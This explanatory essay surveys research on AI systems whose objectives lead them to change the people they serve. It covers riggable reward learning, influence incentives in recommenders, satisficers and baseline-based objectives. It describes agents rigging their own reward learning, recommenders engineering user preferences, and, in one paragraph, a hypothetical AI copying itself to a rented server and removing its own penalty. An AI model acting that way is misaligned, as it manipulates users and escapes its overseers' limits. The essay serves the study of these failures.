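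A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent they ask. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the outcome. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward is for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

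Riggable learning can also make an agent give up reward for nothing. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 point from asking the father, even though asking her makes things worse by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to a policy that is certain to do worse on all of them.

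They also trained agents on a small grid where the father stands one square from the start and the mother two squares away on the other side. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned never to ask. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct reward function. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer, and its true reward averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that relied on the mother.

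A wellbeing target that follows current behaviour is riggable in this sense, because the system's policy changes what it will learn. An assistant could also plausibly act like the agent that never asks. If a check-in is likely to show that someone needs more company than currently estimated, an assistant scored against the current estimate does better by not checking in.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for homeostatic agents, because part of the case for their safety is that they readily accept new targets. The agent could instead learn what the target would have been if the agent had never been switched on, but the designers would then have to specify a great deal rigorously in advance.

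### When every best policy changes the person

A person whose needs change may have no single correct reward function for a system to find. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. Their version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

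In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and then rates seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. No policy is best by both his original and his new ratings, so Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

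A designer might try to avoid taking sides by judging every moment according to how Bob feels at that moment. This is the "real-time reward" objective:

total = R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …, with each step scored by the person's state at that step

Over two steps, showing Bob the content scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the highest-scoring policy for three or more steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The drift model's loss has the same form, since it measures the gap at each step from the person's need at that step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks and other engagement also implicitly optimize this objective.

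Some people would argue that converting Bob may be right if the later Bob really gets 100 from each step. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's ratings over time and compare them between his earlier and later selves, and philosophers dispute both. The early Bob could not fix the problem by reporting a larger objection, because the later Bob could respond with a larger endorsement, and so on without end. In the drift model, the equivalent assumption is that a gap of 5 matters equally to someone who needs 50 and to someone who has learned to need 10.

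The mathematics also doesn't distinguish bad influence from good. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired but wants them once she has energy. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two alike, even though many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

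An influence incentive exists when every best policy for an objective changes how the person evaluates things, compared with how those evaluations would have developed under an "inaction policy". Written out, for every optimal policy π*,

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

In the drift model, whether there is an influence incentive depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means that the person never had the system and found company elsewhere, their need stays at 50. The squared gap alone then creates no influence incentive, because the best policy also leaves the need at 50. Adding the cost creates one, and the long-run planner lowers the need by 40.

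Inaction could also mean supplying nothing to someone who has no other company. Their need would then fall to 10 anyway, and the planner's tapering would only slow the fall. By this standard, a system that always supplied the full need would influence the person far more, because it would keep their need at 50. The first reading fits the idea of an innate level better. Carroll and colleagues have to make a similar choice in an example about clickbait. They count showing ordinary news as inaction and call this somewhat arbitrary.

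Their definition deliberately includes side effects. The system that looks one step ahead doesn't count the fall in need as a benefit, because its calculation covers only the current step. Earlier definitions of influence incentives left out such accidental effects, partly because researchers assumed they would be less harmful. In the drift model, these side effects lower the person's need from 50 to 30.

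Carroll and colleagues' first theorem gives a condition under which a long enough horizon guarantees an influence incentive. It covers cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and a one-way change from one state to the other that only the system can trigger. If some policy earns a higher average reward after the change than any policy could earn without it, then for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward brings about the change. This is because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain accumulates at every later step.

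The need in the drift model changes gradually and can recover, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but similar arithmetic does. Only full provision keeps the need at 50, and its loss is 500 a step. If the system supplies nothing, the loss eventually falls to 100 a step, plus an additional total of about 6,860 while the person adjusts. The reduction of 400 a step offsets that additional loss in just over 17 steps.

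### Why short horizons are no cure

If long horizons give a system an incentive to influence people, a designer might limit it to short ones. Researchers had disagreed about whether this would work. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take time. A system that optimises over five steps can't learn a strategy that needs ten. A longer horizon also gives the benefits of influence more time to outweigh the losses. The system can convert Bob in one step, but doing so becomes worthwhile only at the third step. In the drift model, the system pushes the need lower with each extra step of planning, until supply reaches zero.

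The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon also lets a system account for harm that appears later. Clickbait brings more reward than ordinary news at first, but it leaves readers disillusioned and less interested in what the system shows them next. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and its test succeeded, according to Carroll and colleagues. They add that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to form addictive habits in its users, which a system with a short horizon would never find.

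There may be no safe horizon length in between. In one constructed example, influencing a person gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving them alone gives 1 on every step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, it is best for every odd horizon and no even one. Real cases are unlikely to be so erratic, but they could well involve several kinds of influence, each favored over its own range of horizons.

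More recent work also gives reasons to doubt short horizons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment may favour short, highly stimulating videos and so shorten people's attention spans, even if nobody intended it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a preference model, which scores chatbot replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. The study generated 3,600 conversations in which a reply could weaken the user's own judgement, for instance because the user had asked what to do. Although the preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored a reply that could have this effect above an available one that could not. The paper suggests that people may also favour such replies in the short term, and that ratings of momentary satisfaction may miss the longer-term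 effect.

Neither paper measures drift in a person's needs, but they make it plausible that judging each reply on its own would leave some harmful influence in place, as the one-step system does in the drift model. That system's short horizon limits how far it pushes the need, which stops at 30 rather than 10.

### Systems that settle for enough

Another option is a satisficer, which accepts any good enough action instead of looking for the best policy. Suppose it accepts any supply within 5 units of the person's need. The result depends on how it chooses among the acceptable amounts. If it picks the smallest, it supplies s − 5 every time and the need settles at 30, as it did with the one-step maximiser. If it picks uniformly at random from the whole range, it supplies the right amount on average. The need then typically stays within about two units of 50, and the loss is about 508 a step.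 That is a higher loss than for any system in the table, though the person does better than with any of the planners.

An even choice isn't always safe. A satisficer that never undersupplies and picks evenly between the need and 5 units above it gives 2.5 units too much on average, and the need rises to 60.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate design. The user names some quantities and a range of acceptable expected totals for them, called an aspiration set. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The agent uses a model of its environment to calculate which totals are still within reach, and updates its aspiration after each step to keep the aspiration achievable. When there is only one quantity, the agent can choose an action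 freely and then mix in some probability of a counteracting action to keep the expected total in range. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* presents the simplest version, which guarantees that the expected value of a variable equals a given number whenever that is feasible. This makes it a close match for holding a setpoint.

Such an agent can do well in the drift model if its aspiration is precise. Over a long run, the model links a person's average need to the average difference between supply and need:

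average s = 50 + 4 × average (x − s)

An agent that keeps the average difference at exactly zero will therefore keep the average need at 50, as long as its readings are unbiased. But if the aspiration allows any average difference from −5 to 5, the need can end up anywhere from 30 to 70. The agent doesn't gain by leaving the allowed range, but its secondary rule for choosing within that range determines where the person's need ends up. A rule that favours actions that use few resources leads to a need of 30 again.

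Targets for expected values also allow extremes. An agent that supplies nothing on half of all days and 100 on the rest meets a target of 50 for expected supply. Dima and colleagues discuss choosing actions that keep the variance low, which would rule this out.

They also propose that the agent use its freedom of choice for safety, by avoiding states from which it might throw its environment into disorder or by staying close to a default policy, perhaps one learned by observing people do similar tasks. They advise against maximising any of these criteria and favour some randomness, since an action chosen at random is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Staying close to what a friend would do might limit drift somewhat. But it restricts the agent's actions, not their effect on the person, and an agent that always supplies slightly too little could look much like a busy friend.

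The design can handle several quantities at once, so a designer could include the need level and require it to stay near 50. This would solve the problem in the model, but only if the designer already knew the innate level. The agent must also observe its environment fully and know the environment's probabilities, whereas a real assistant would have to estimate what a person needs and how quickly they adapt.

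Critics of mild optimisation also argue that a mild optimiser may build a strong one. For example, an AI might have the goal of keeping exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a small penalty for every effort it makes. The penalty would stop it from building a fortress around the bin, but it could still rent a server, copy its code there, remove the penalty from the copy, and let the copy work tirelessly to raise the chance of having exactly 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%. The original AI would gain a little with almost no effort.

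Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but disputes that the copy would have no downside, since the original agent would be accountable for what the copy did. Pihlakas also argues that no powerful agent should have only one goal. A properly built copy would respect the original's other targets, and would stop strengthening the walls once its effort was more useful elsewhere.

That reply works when the agent's other targets cover the damage, but in the drift model they might not. If a mild assistant handed the scheduling of its conversations to a long-range planner with the same loss function, the planner would minimize its loss by supplying none. The change might never show up in the assistant's targets for sleep or exercise. The assistant would need another target for whatever the person loses when they come to need less company, and a designer would have to decide what that is.

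## The view that the target should follow people as they change

A designer who doesn't want to judge what someone loses by needing less company could leave that judgement to the person. On this view, the system keeps re-estimating its target from people as they are now, so if their needs change, it meets the new ones.

### Why the present person should decide

People as they are now have to live with the results of the system's actions. Suppose a man loved parties at thirty and prefers quiet evenings at seventy. A friend who keeps inviting him to parties for the sake of his younger self is ignoring what he wants now, and an assistant that still used his old target would keep making the same mistake.

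People also have authority over their own lives, including the authority to change. Someone who finds religion, has a child or moves from a city to a village often starts to want new things, and they don't have to prove to anyone that the change was an improvement. If a system ignored such changes until a designer approved them, the designer would control part of the user's life.

Needs also change with age, illness and learning, and a fixed target can hide these changes because it shapes people's needs too. Suppose an illness raises someone's innate level from 50 to 60 in the drift model, with the same a and k as before, but the system keeps supplying 50. The person gets used to the shortage, much as people with adaptive preferences do, so their need settles at 52 instead of 60. A system that followed an unbiased reading would let the need rise to 60 and would supply 60.

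### Adapting to disability

Many disabled people report good lives. *Stable value sets, psychological well-being, and the disability paradox* (2013) describes the paradox that severely disabled people report more wellbeing than others expect. One explanation is that people adjust their values and expectations after an injury, though they may also come to use rating scales differently. Outsiders often explain these reports away, and a sceptic would say disabled people have merely lowered their standards to fit poor options.

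The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) disputes this in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*. She distinguishes local quality of life, meaning quality of life in one area such as mobility, from overall quality of life. Disability makes some areas harder, but it can improve others enough to leave the person better off overall. Barnes quotes the writer Rebecca Atkinson, who was slowly going blind and felt inclined to refuse a cure, and the lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson, who took great pleasure in speeding through the streets in her power wheelchair.

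Barnes accepts that such testimony can be wrong, but she thinks it is much better evidence than the guesses of people who have never been disabled. She also warns that the sceptic's argument may be circular, because a preference counts as adaptive only if it accommodates something bad, and whether disability is bad is the point in dispute. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), Barnes adds that people have often dismissed what marginalised groups said about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and that these dismissals were mistaken and harmful.

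The idea of adaptive preferences doesn't require dismissing all such testimony, but according to *Hedonic Damages and Disability*, a law review article, writers have nearly always used it to justify disregarding what people say they want. *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (Stramondo, 2021) argues that the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on wellbeing, would both reject a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives.

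But testimony supports some claims better than others. In *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) imagines Anita, a deaf woman who says she is happy and values being deaf. Her experience makes her the best judge of whether she is happy and what she values. If she has always been deaf and says she would have been no better off hearing, she is comparing her life with one she has never had. Marsh notes that hearing people face the same limit when they say deafness would have made them less happy. Disabled people also disagree among themselves. In a study Marsh cites, 58% of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped.

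A user of the imaginary assistant is in Anita's position. They can say better than anyone whether they are getting enough reassurance now, but judging setpoint drift depends on whether they would have been better off if they had never come to need so much, and they are much less able to say that.

Barnes's defence also has a limit that matters for these systems. In standard cases of adaptive preference, such as women who call themselves happy in abusive relationships, one person or group exploits another to gain power. Barnes agrees that this is a good reason to doubt what the victims say about their quality of life. She argues that disability is different because it is not fundamentally something one group does to another. If a firm's system lowers users' need for company in order to save money, as the long-range planner did in the drift model, that comes much closer to exploitation.

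### When adapting is rational

Adapting to limited options can also make sense in ordinary life. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports that even Martha Nussbaum, a leading critic of adaptive preferences, thinks it is often good to give up a dream such as being the best opera singer in the world. People may do better by pursuing what they can get than by longing for something out of reach. One test of whether an adapted preference deserves respect is whether the person endorses it on reflection. This leaves the judgement to the person as they are now, but whatever changed the preference may also have changed what they would endorse.

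*What are Adaptive Preferences?* also argues that a preference can be a good guide to someone's interests but a poor guide to what others owe them. A poor widow may rationally go hungry so that her children can eat, but her choice does not reduce her claim to food. Similarly, a user's lowered need for company could be rational even if the people around them still owe them more company than they now ask for.

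### Finding out what one liked all along

A change in what someone chooses may also reveal a preference they already had. A person who joins a choir at a friend's urging and then goes every week may always have had a taste for singing. In that case the old target was wrong, and following the person corrects it.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model this process. A consumer has fixed tastes but doesn't know what they are, and a provider chooses what she tries. Let x list the amount of each good in an experience, and let β list how much she really enjoys a unit of each. Her enjoyment is then

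u = α + x·β + ε

where α is a baseline she knows and ε is luck. She estimates β from all her past experiences, choosing the values that fit them with the smallest total squared error. After each new experience, she updates:

new estimate = old estimate + ω × (actual enjoyment − expected enjoyment)

The weights ω divide the surprise among the goods, and they depend on which goods she has tried before and in what combinations.

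Suppose an hour with friends is really worth 8 to someone, and an hour with an assistant is worth 4. They have tried each once, on its own, and by chance both seemed worth 6. The table shows what they would learn from one more evening if chance had no effect on it and the baseline were zero.

| Evening | Expected | Actual | New estimate for friends | New estimate for assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
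| 1 hour with friends | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 hour with the assistant | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 hour of each | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 1½ hours with friends, 1 with the assistant | 15 | 16 | 6.35 | 6.24 |

Doing either activity alone moves the person's estimate of it towards the truth. They learn nothing from an hour of each, because their two errors cancel out, so a provider could offer that mixture indefinitely without the person learning which part they enjoy. The last evening misleads them because they notice only that it went well overall. Friends were better than expected and the assistant was worse, but they give the assistant some of the credit, which raises an estimate that was already too high.

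A person never learns the value of a good that nobody offers them. Della Lena and colleagues prove that trying goods one at a time, each equally often, gives the smallest possible total error. For n goods, t experiences of a standard size, and luck with variance σ², the expected total squared error is then σ²n²/t.

A provider can slow a person's learning without knowing what the person gets wrong, by repeating the combinations of activities the person already has most often. Suppose someone has spent one evening on an hour of each activity alone, and four evenings on an hour of both. They have nine times as much information about the combined value of the two activities as about the difference between them. Another evening with an hour of each raises that ratio to 11 to 1. Spending both hours on one activity instead, such as seeing friends, lowers the ratio between what they know best and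 what they know least to about 4.5 to 1. Della Lena and colleagues link this repetition to popularity bias, the tendency of recommender systems to show people more of what is already popular.

Whether a provider wants to correct a consumer's mistakes about her own tastes depends on profit. In one version of the model, a monopolist knows both her true tastes and her mistakes, and cares a lot about future sales. If she overrates a product so much that it earns more than any other product would if she valued that one correctly, the monopolist offers combinations that preserve her mistake. If another product would earn more once she knew how much she liked it, the monopolist helps her find out.

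Discovery is therefore a good reason to follow people only if the system lets them learn. A system that observes only choices can't tell whether a user has discovered a taste for its company or credits it for the effects of something else. Offering the activities separately would help tell these apart. But the model assumes that experience reveals tastes without changing them. A user who goes from four requests for reassurance a day to seven may have come to need more reassurance without discovering anything about themselves.

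### Contentment that the system produced

Under a rule that follows people as they are, the system serves whatever needs and preferences it has given them. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, for example, the rule supports showing him more conspiracy theories. Likewise, suppose the long-range planner in the drift model has lowered someone's need from 50 to 10. If the system then starts following the person, it supplies 10 and records a perfect match. The innate pull may slowly raise the need again, but the rule gives the system no reason to raise it.

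Barnes's work suggests part of an answer. She holds that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not. She also argues that parents who refuse to vaccinate a child against polio act wrongly, even if the child's life might go well overall with the resulting disability. We can therefore accept someone's judgement of their present life without approving of what caused them to live that way. A defender of the view could let the target follow people as they change and use separate rules to limit what the system may do to them.

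A theory of wellbeing could also discount some engineered contentment. According to DeGrazia and Millum, people do well when they enjoy their experiences and satisfy the desires that matter to their life story. In their theory, enjoyment counts for more when its object is real, and satisfying a desire counts for more when the desire is informed and rational. Comfort that depends on believing the assistant loves you would therefore count for less, though it would still count for something. The theory gives no such reason to discount the comfort of a user who knows exactly what the assistant is.

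### Consent, exit, choice and limits on means

People who start therapy agree to a process that may change them, and an assistant could likewise ask permission before doing anything likely to change what a user needs. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) points out that users of recommender systems do not usually give informed consent, and that online services often present their terms as "take it or leave it". Informed consent would also require a forecast of the drift, whose real size is unknown. Asking again at intervals only partly helps, because the person who answers has already changed. In the drift model, the need goes from 50 to 70 by at most one unit a week, so a user could accept every step without ever agreeing to the total change.

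Being able to leave easily protects people who notice that something is wrong. Someone whose need has fallen to 30 and who gets 25 may not notice. Someone whose need has risen to 70 may want to leave but find it hard. If they turn to friends who can supply 50, they start 20 short, although 50 would have been enough before they used the system. The system could make leaving easier by keeping supply 5 below the need, which would bring the need back to 50 in about 14 weeks. The user could decide when to stop. An effective right to leave would include this help, but a company that earns money from each conversation would have little reason to offer it.

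Choice among systems lets people avoid a provider whose effects they dislike, but they judge the alternatives by their present needs. A user whose need has reached 70 would be dissatisfied with a rival that supplied 50, even if 50 would suit a newcomer. Competition could then favour the systems that raise people's needs. Choice would work better for new users, especially if they could hear from people who had used each system for years. Della Lena and colleagues leave competition between providers to future work, so we can't tell from their model whether rivals would help people discover their tastes or exploit the same mistakes.

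Limiting the means a system may use is the most effective protection against it deliberately engineering what people want, because the limits apply whatever a person ends up wanting. A designer could forbid deception, hidden persuasion and the concealment of alternatives. Varshney proposes testing how well recommender systems respect autonomy by giving many users the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological scale that measures, among other things, how far people act in line with who they are and how easily others control them.

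Ben Colburn claims that hidden influence makes the preferences it produces defective, but Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with them. If Bruckner is right, a designer can still forbid hidden influence because it is a bad way to treat people, but needs a reason other than the influence itself to disregard the preferences that result.

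However, the setpoint can drift even when the system uses no forbidden methods. An assistant could answer every request for reassurance honestly, and the user could know exactly how the assistant worked, yet the requests could still rise from four a day to seven.

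## The view that the target should rest on a baseline the system did not shape

If a user goes from asking for reassurance four times a day to seven, an assistant that bases its target on the user's current behavior will aim for seven. Some researchers would instead judge a system against a baseline, which is the preferences or level of need the person had before using it, or would have had without it. In the drift model, this means aiming for the innate level of 50 instead of the current reading.

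Supporters of this view hope that a system will have no reason to change people if changing them cannot improve its score. Current readings can also be misleading evidence of what people want. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content-moderation campaign. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign, and they stayed more engaged after it ended. A system that read their preferences at that point would have mistaken some of the campaign's effect for their own tastes.

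### Ways to set the baseline

The simplest method is to learn a person's preferences once, at the start, and score everything the system does later by that frozen copy. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, call this the initial-reward objective. It uses the person's first state, θ₀, at every step:

total = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + …

In the drift model, a system with a bias of 5 would read 55 at the start and supply 55 from then on. The need would settle at 54 instead of 70. The bias would still cause some drift, but the drift would no longer compound.

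People also change for reasons unrelated to the system, and a frozen copy does not reflect those changes. A designer could instead score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. If an illness raised someone's innate level to 60, this baseline would rise too.

Armstrong and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that learn their reward function as they go. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't influence. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence it. The agent can still write a message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have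 been there.

To build such a learner, the designer picks a default policy π, which need not be the agent's own. For each possible environment μ, the designer works out which histories h that policy would produce and what the learning process would conclude from them:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h), summed over histories h

The agent's actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so the agent can learn the answer but can't influence it. In the grid experiment with the two parents, the default policy was to walk to the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight for the doctor's reward and scored 0.9, while the ordinary agent's true score was −0.1. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary agent scored 9.5 because it first walked over to get an answer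 it could already predict.

These agents had access to what each parent would say, but a real designer would have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which analyses a similar design, adds that a reward function outside the agent's influence is harder to specify and takes more computation to optimise.

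### Ignoring the gains from changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, concentrate on how the system profits from a change in someone's preferences. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. When their agent compares actions, it leaves out any benefit that comes through the delicate part. Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. The two ways of scoring an action are

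ordinary score = U(a, Z as it would be after a)

path-specific score = U(a, Z as it would be after ā)

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to get the higher reward. The path-specific calculation assumes the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

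The designer still has to estimate what Z would be after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or holding the state fixed. Freezing a person's initial preferences is a special case of their method. These estimates generally require a simulation or extra assumptions, because experiments alone can't isolate effects along one causal path beyond a single time step.

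In the drift model, the outcome depends heavily on where the baseline starts. When each unit of supply cost 10, the long-range planner lowered the person's need to 10 to save on supply later. A path-specific planner that restarts its baseline from the person's present need at every decision doesn't count those later savings. It therefore behaves like the system that planned only one step ahead, and the need settles at 30.

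The table shows where the need settles under each kind of scoring. It assumes that without the system people would find the company they need elsewhere, and that any bias also affects the baseline reading. Each column is a separate case. Readings are biased only in the first, and there is a cost only in the second, where the system plans far ahead.

| Need used for scoring | Readings 5 too high | Each unit costs 10 | Innate level rises to 60 |
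|---|---|---|---|
| Current need | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Current need, path-specific | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Need at the start | 54 | 46 | 52 |
| Need without the system | 54 | 46 | 60 |

Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in a simulated recommender system, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific scoring slowed this change without much loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat. They conclude that removing the incentive is enough only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove. Needs that adapt to supply do not meet this condition.

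The no-system baseline does best across the three cases, but the designer has to estimate a life that the person didn't lead.

### A simulation of the missing life

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to make that estimate with simulated users. They represented each user's preferences and each item of content as directions on a circle, with engagement highest when the two matched. After each choice, users moved towards preferences that they expected their future feed to satisfy, while giving weight to the ones they already had. Most users' preferences started near 130°. The researchers made users choose most predictably when their preferences were near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

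A real platform can record users' choices but not their preferences. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on recorded sequences of feeds and choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The network learned to infer the preferences that best explained what users picked next. They could then use it to forecast how preferences would change under a recommender not yet deployed.

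The researchers listed some "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and treated large departures from these as suspect, rather than trying to define good changes. One safe reference was a user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice. The other was "natural" shifts, ideally the changes people would undergo if they could see and weigh all the available content for themselves. Since nobody can do that, the researchers approximated these shifts with a recommender that picks content at random. With random feeds, the simulated users drifted towards 80°, away from where the trained recommenders pushed them.

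To measure the distance from a safe shift, they took the content x that a user chose at each step and compared its value under two sets of preferences u:

D = Σ (value of xₜ under actual uₜ − value of xₜ under safe uₜ)

The distance is large when users enjoy what they get only because their preferences have moved. The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. Rearranged, that is

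(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × current value + ν₁ × initial value + ν₂ × natural value

The researchers gave the three values equal weight. These are the average totals per user when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences (engagement) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
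| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty lowers the long-term recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, and raises value judged by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. Some rise was expected, because the recommender trained on that score. The table is more informative about the loss of engagement and about how little the original users would have valued the content that later engaged them most.

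A platform would have to train its recommender on its own model of users. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender scored 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences, while the unpenalised one scored 6.40 and −1.24. The learned model overrated the manipulative system, estimating the score shown as −0.08 in the table at 1.28, but it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one.

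All of this comes from a 2022 simulation in which the researchers chose how preferences change and made manipulation benefit the system. They warn that real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and that a model might need far more data to capture this.

### Tests with real people

No published study appears to have trained a recommender with this penalty and tested it on real users. In the nearest test of the random baseline, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) gave random feeds to about 2 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Their time on the platform fell by 35% over a month, and afterwards their political attitudes were indistinguishable from those of people who had kept the ranked feed. If this result holds more widely, a penalty based on random feeds would prevent little change in political attitudes and would reduce engagement considerably.

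A random feed is also a doubtful stand-in for having no system. The users it affected most switched to other apps, which may have recommenders of their own. The random posts came from creators whose incentives hadn't changed, since nearly everyone else still had ranked feeds. Kalra's users had all been on the platform before the experiment, so the results show the effect of removing personalisation but don't show what those people would have been like if they had never had it.

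Even a fixed sequence of recommendations can affect what people say they like. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, showed crowdworkers comics from five series. Two groups saw the same number from each series in different orders. Within half an hour, their average enjoyment of one series differed by 0.57 points on a nine-point scale. This may be only a brief effect of repetition, but a baseline measured at sign-up can still depend on what the person has just been shown.

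### Locking in a bad start

How good a frozen baseline is depends on when the system learned it. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest by chance, the best policy under the same objective would be to draw him back in, even though he would now strongly object. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because while he is locked in he will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

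Their more ordinary example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained on his starting preferences may encourage this thinking, even if he would have questioned it later.

Lock-in can also prolong dependence. Suppose someone starts using an assistant during a hard month that has raised their need from 50 to 60. An unbiased system that tracked their need as it changed would only slow their recovery, but one that fixed its target at the first reading would keep supplying 60, and their need would never fall below 58.

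A first reading can also be unrepresentative. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied how people's moral preferences change over time and found different mechanisms in different participants. Some came to consider fewer factors in their decisions. The study argues that these mechanisms call for different responses from an AI system. A frozen baseline excludes every later change, including changes that come from learning. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a snapshot may misrepresent someone's longer-term commitments.

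Defenders of baselines can answer much of this by using the no-system version, which tracks how the person would have changed without the system. If Charlie would have questioned his habits without the chatbot, his baseline changes when he would have questioned them. In the hard month, the baseline falls back to 50 at the pace the person would have recovered. But this target leaves out helping anyone improve faster, or further, than they would have alone.

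### The poet who hates his life

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. He would dislike being a poet and rate each step of that life at −10. The initial-reward objective still favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, because that life satisfies the preferences he started with.

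The example suggests that a system scored on fixed preferences can still have a reason to change people. Derek's change of heart doesn't raise the assistant's score, but the assistant can't give him the poet's life without causing it. Using the no-system baseline doesn't help, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so his "natural" preferences also favour making him a poet.

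One reply is to let the system maximise people's current ratings, but only with policies under which their preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. Derek would then be free of the push. In the drift model, this rule gives the right answer, a steady supply of 50, as long as the person would have found enough company without the system. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing.

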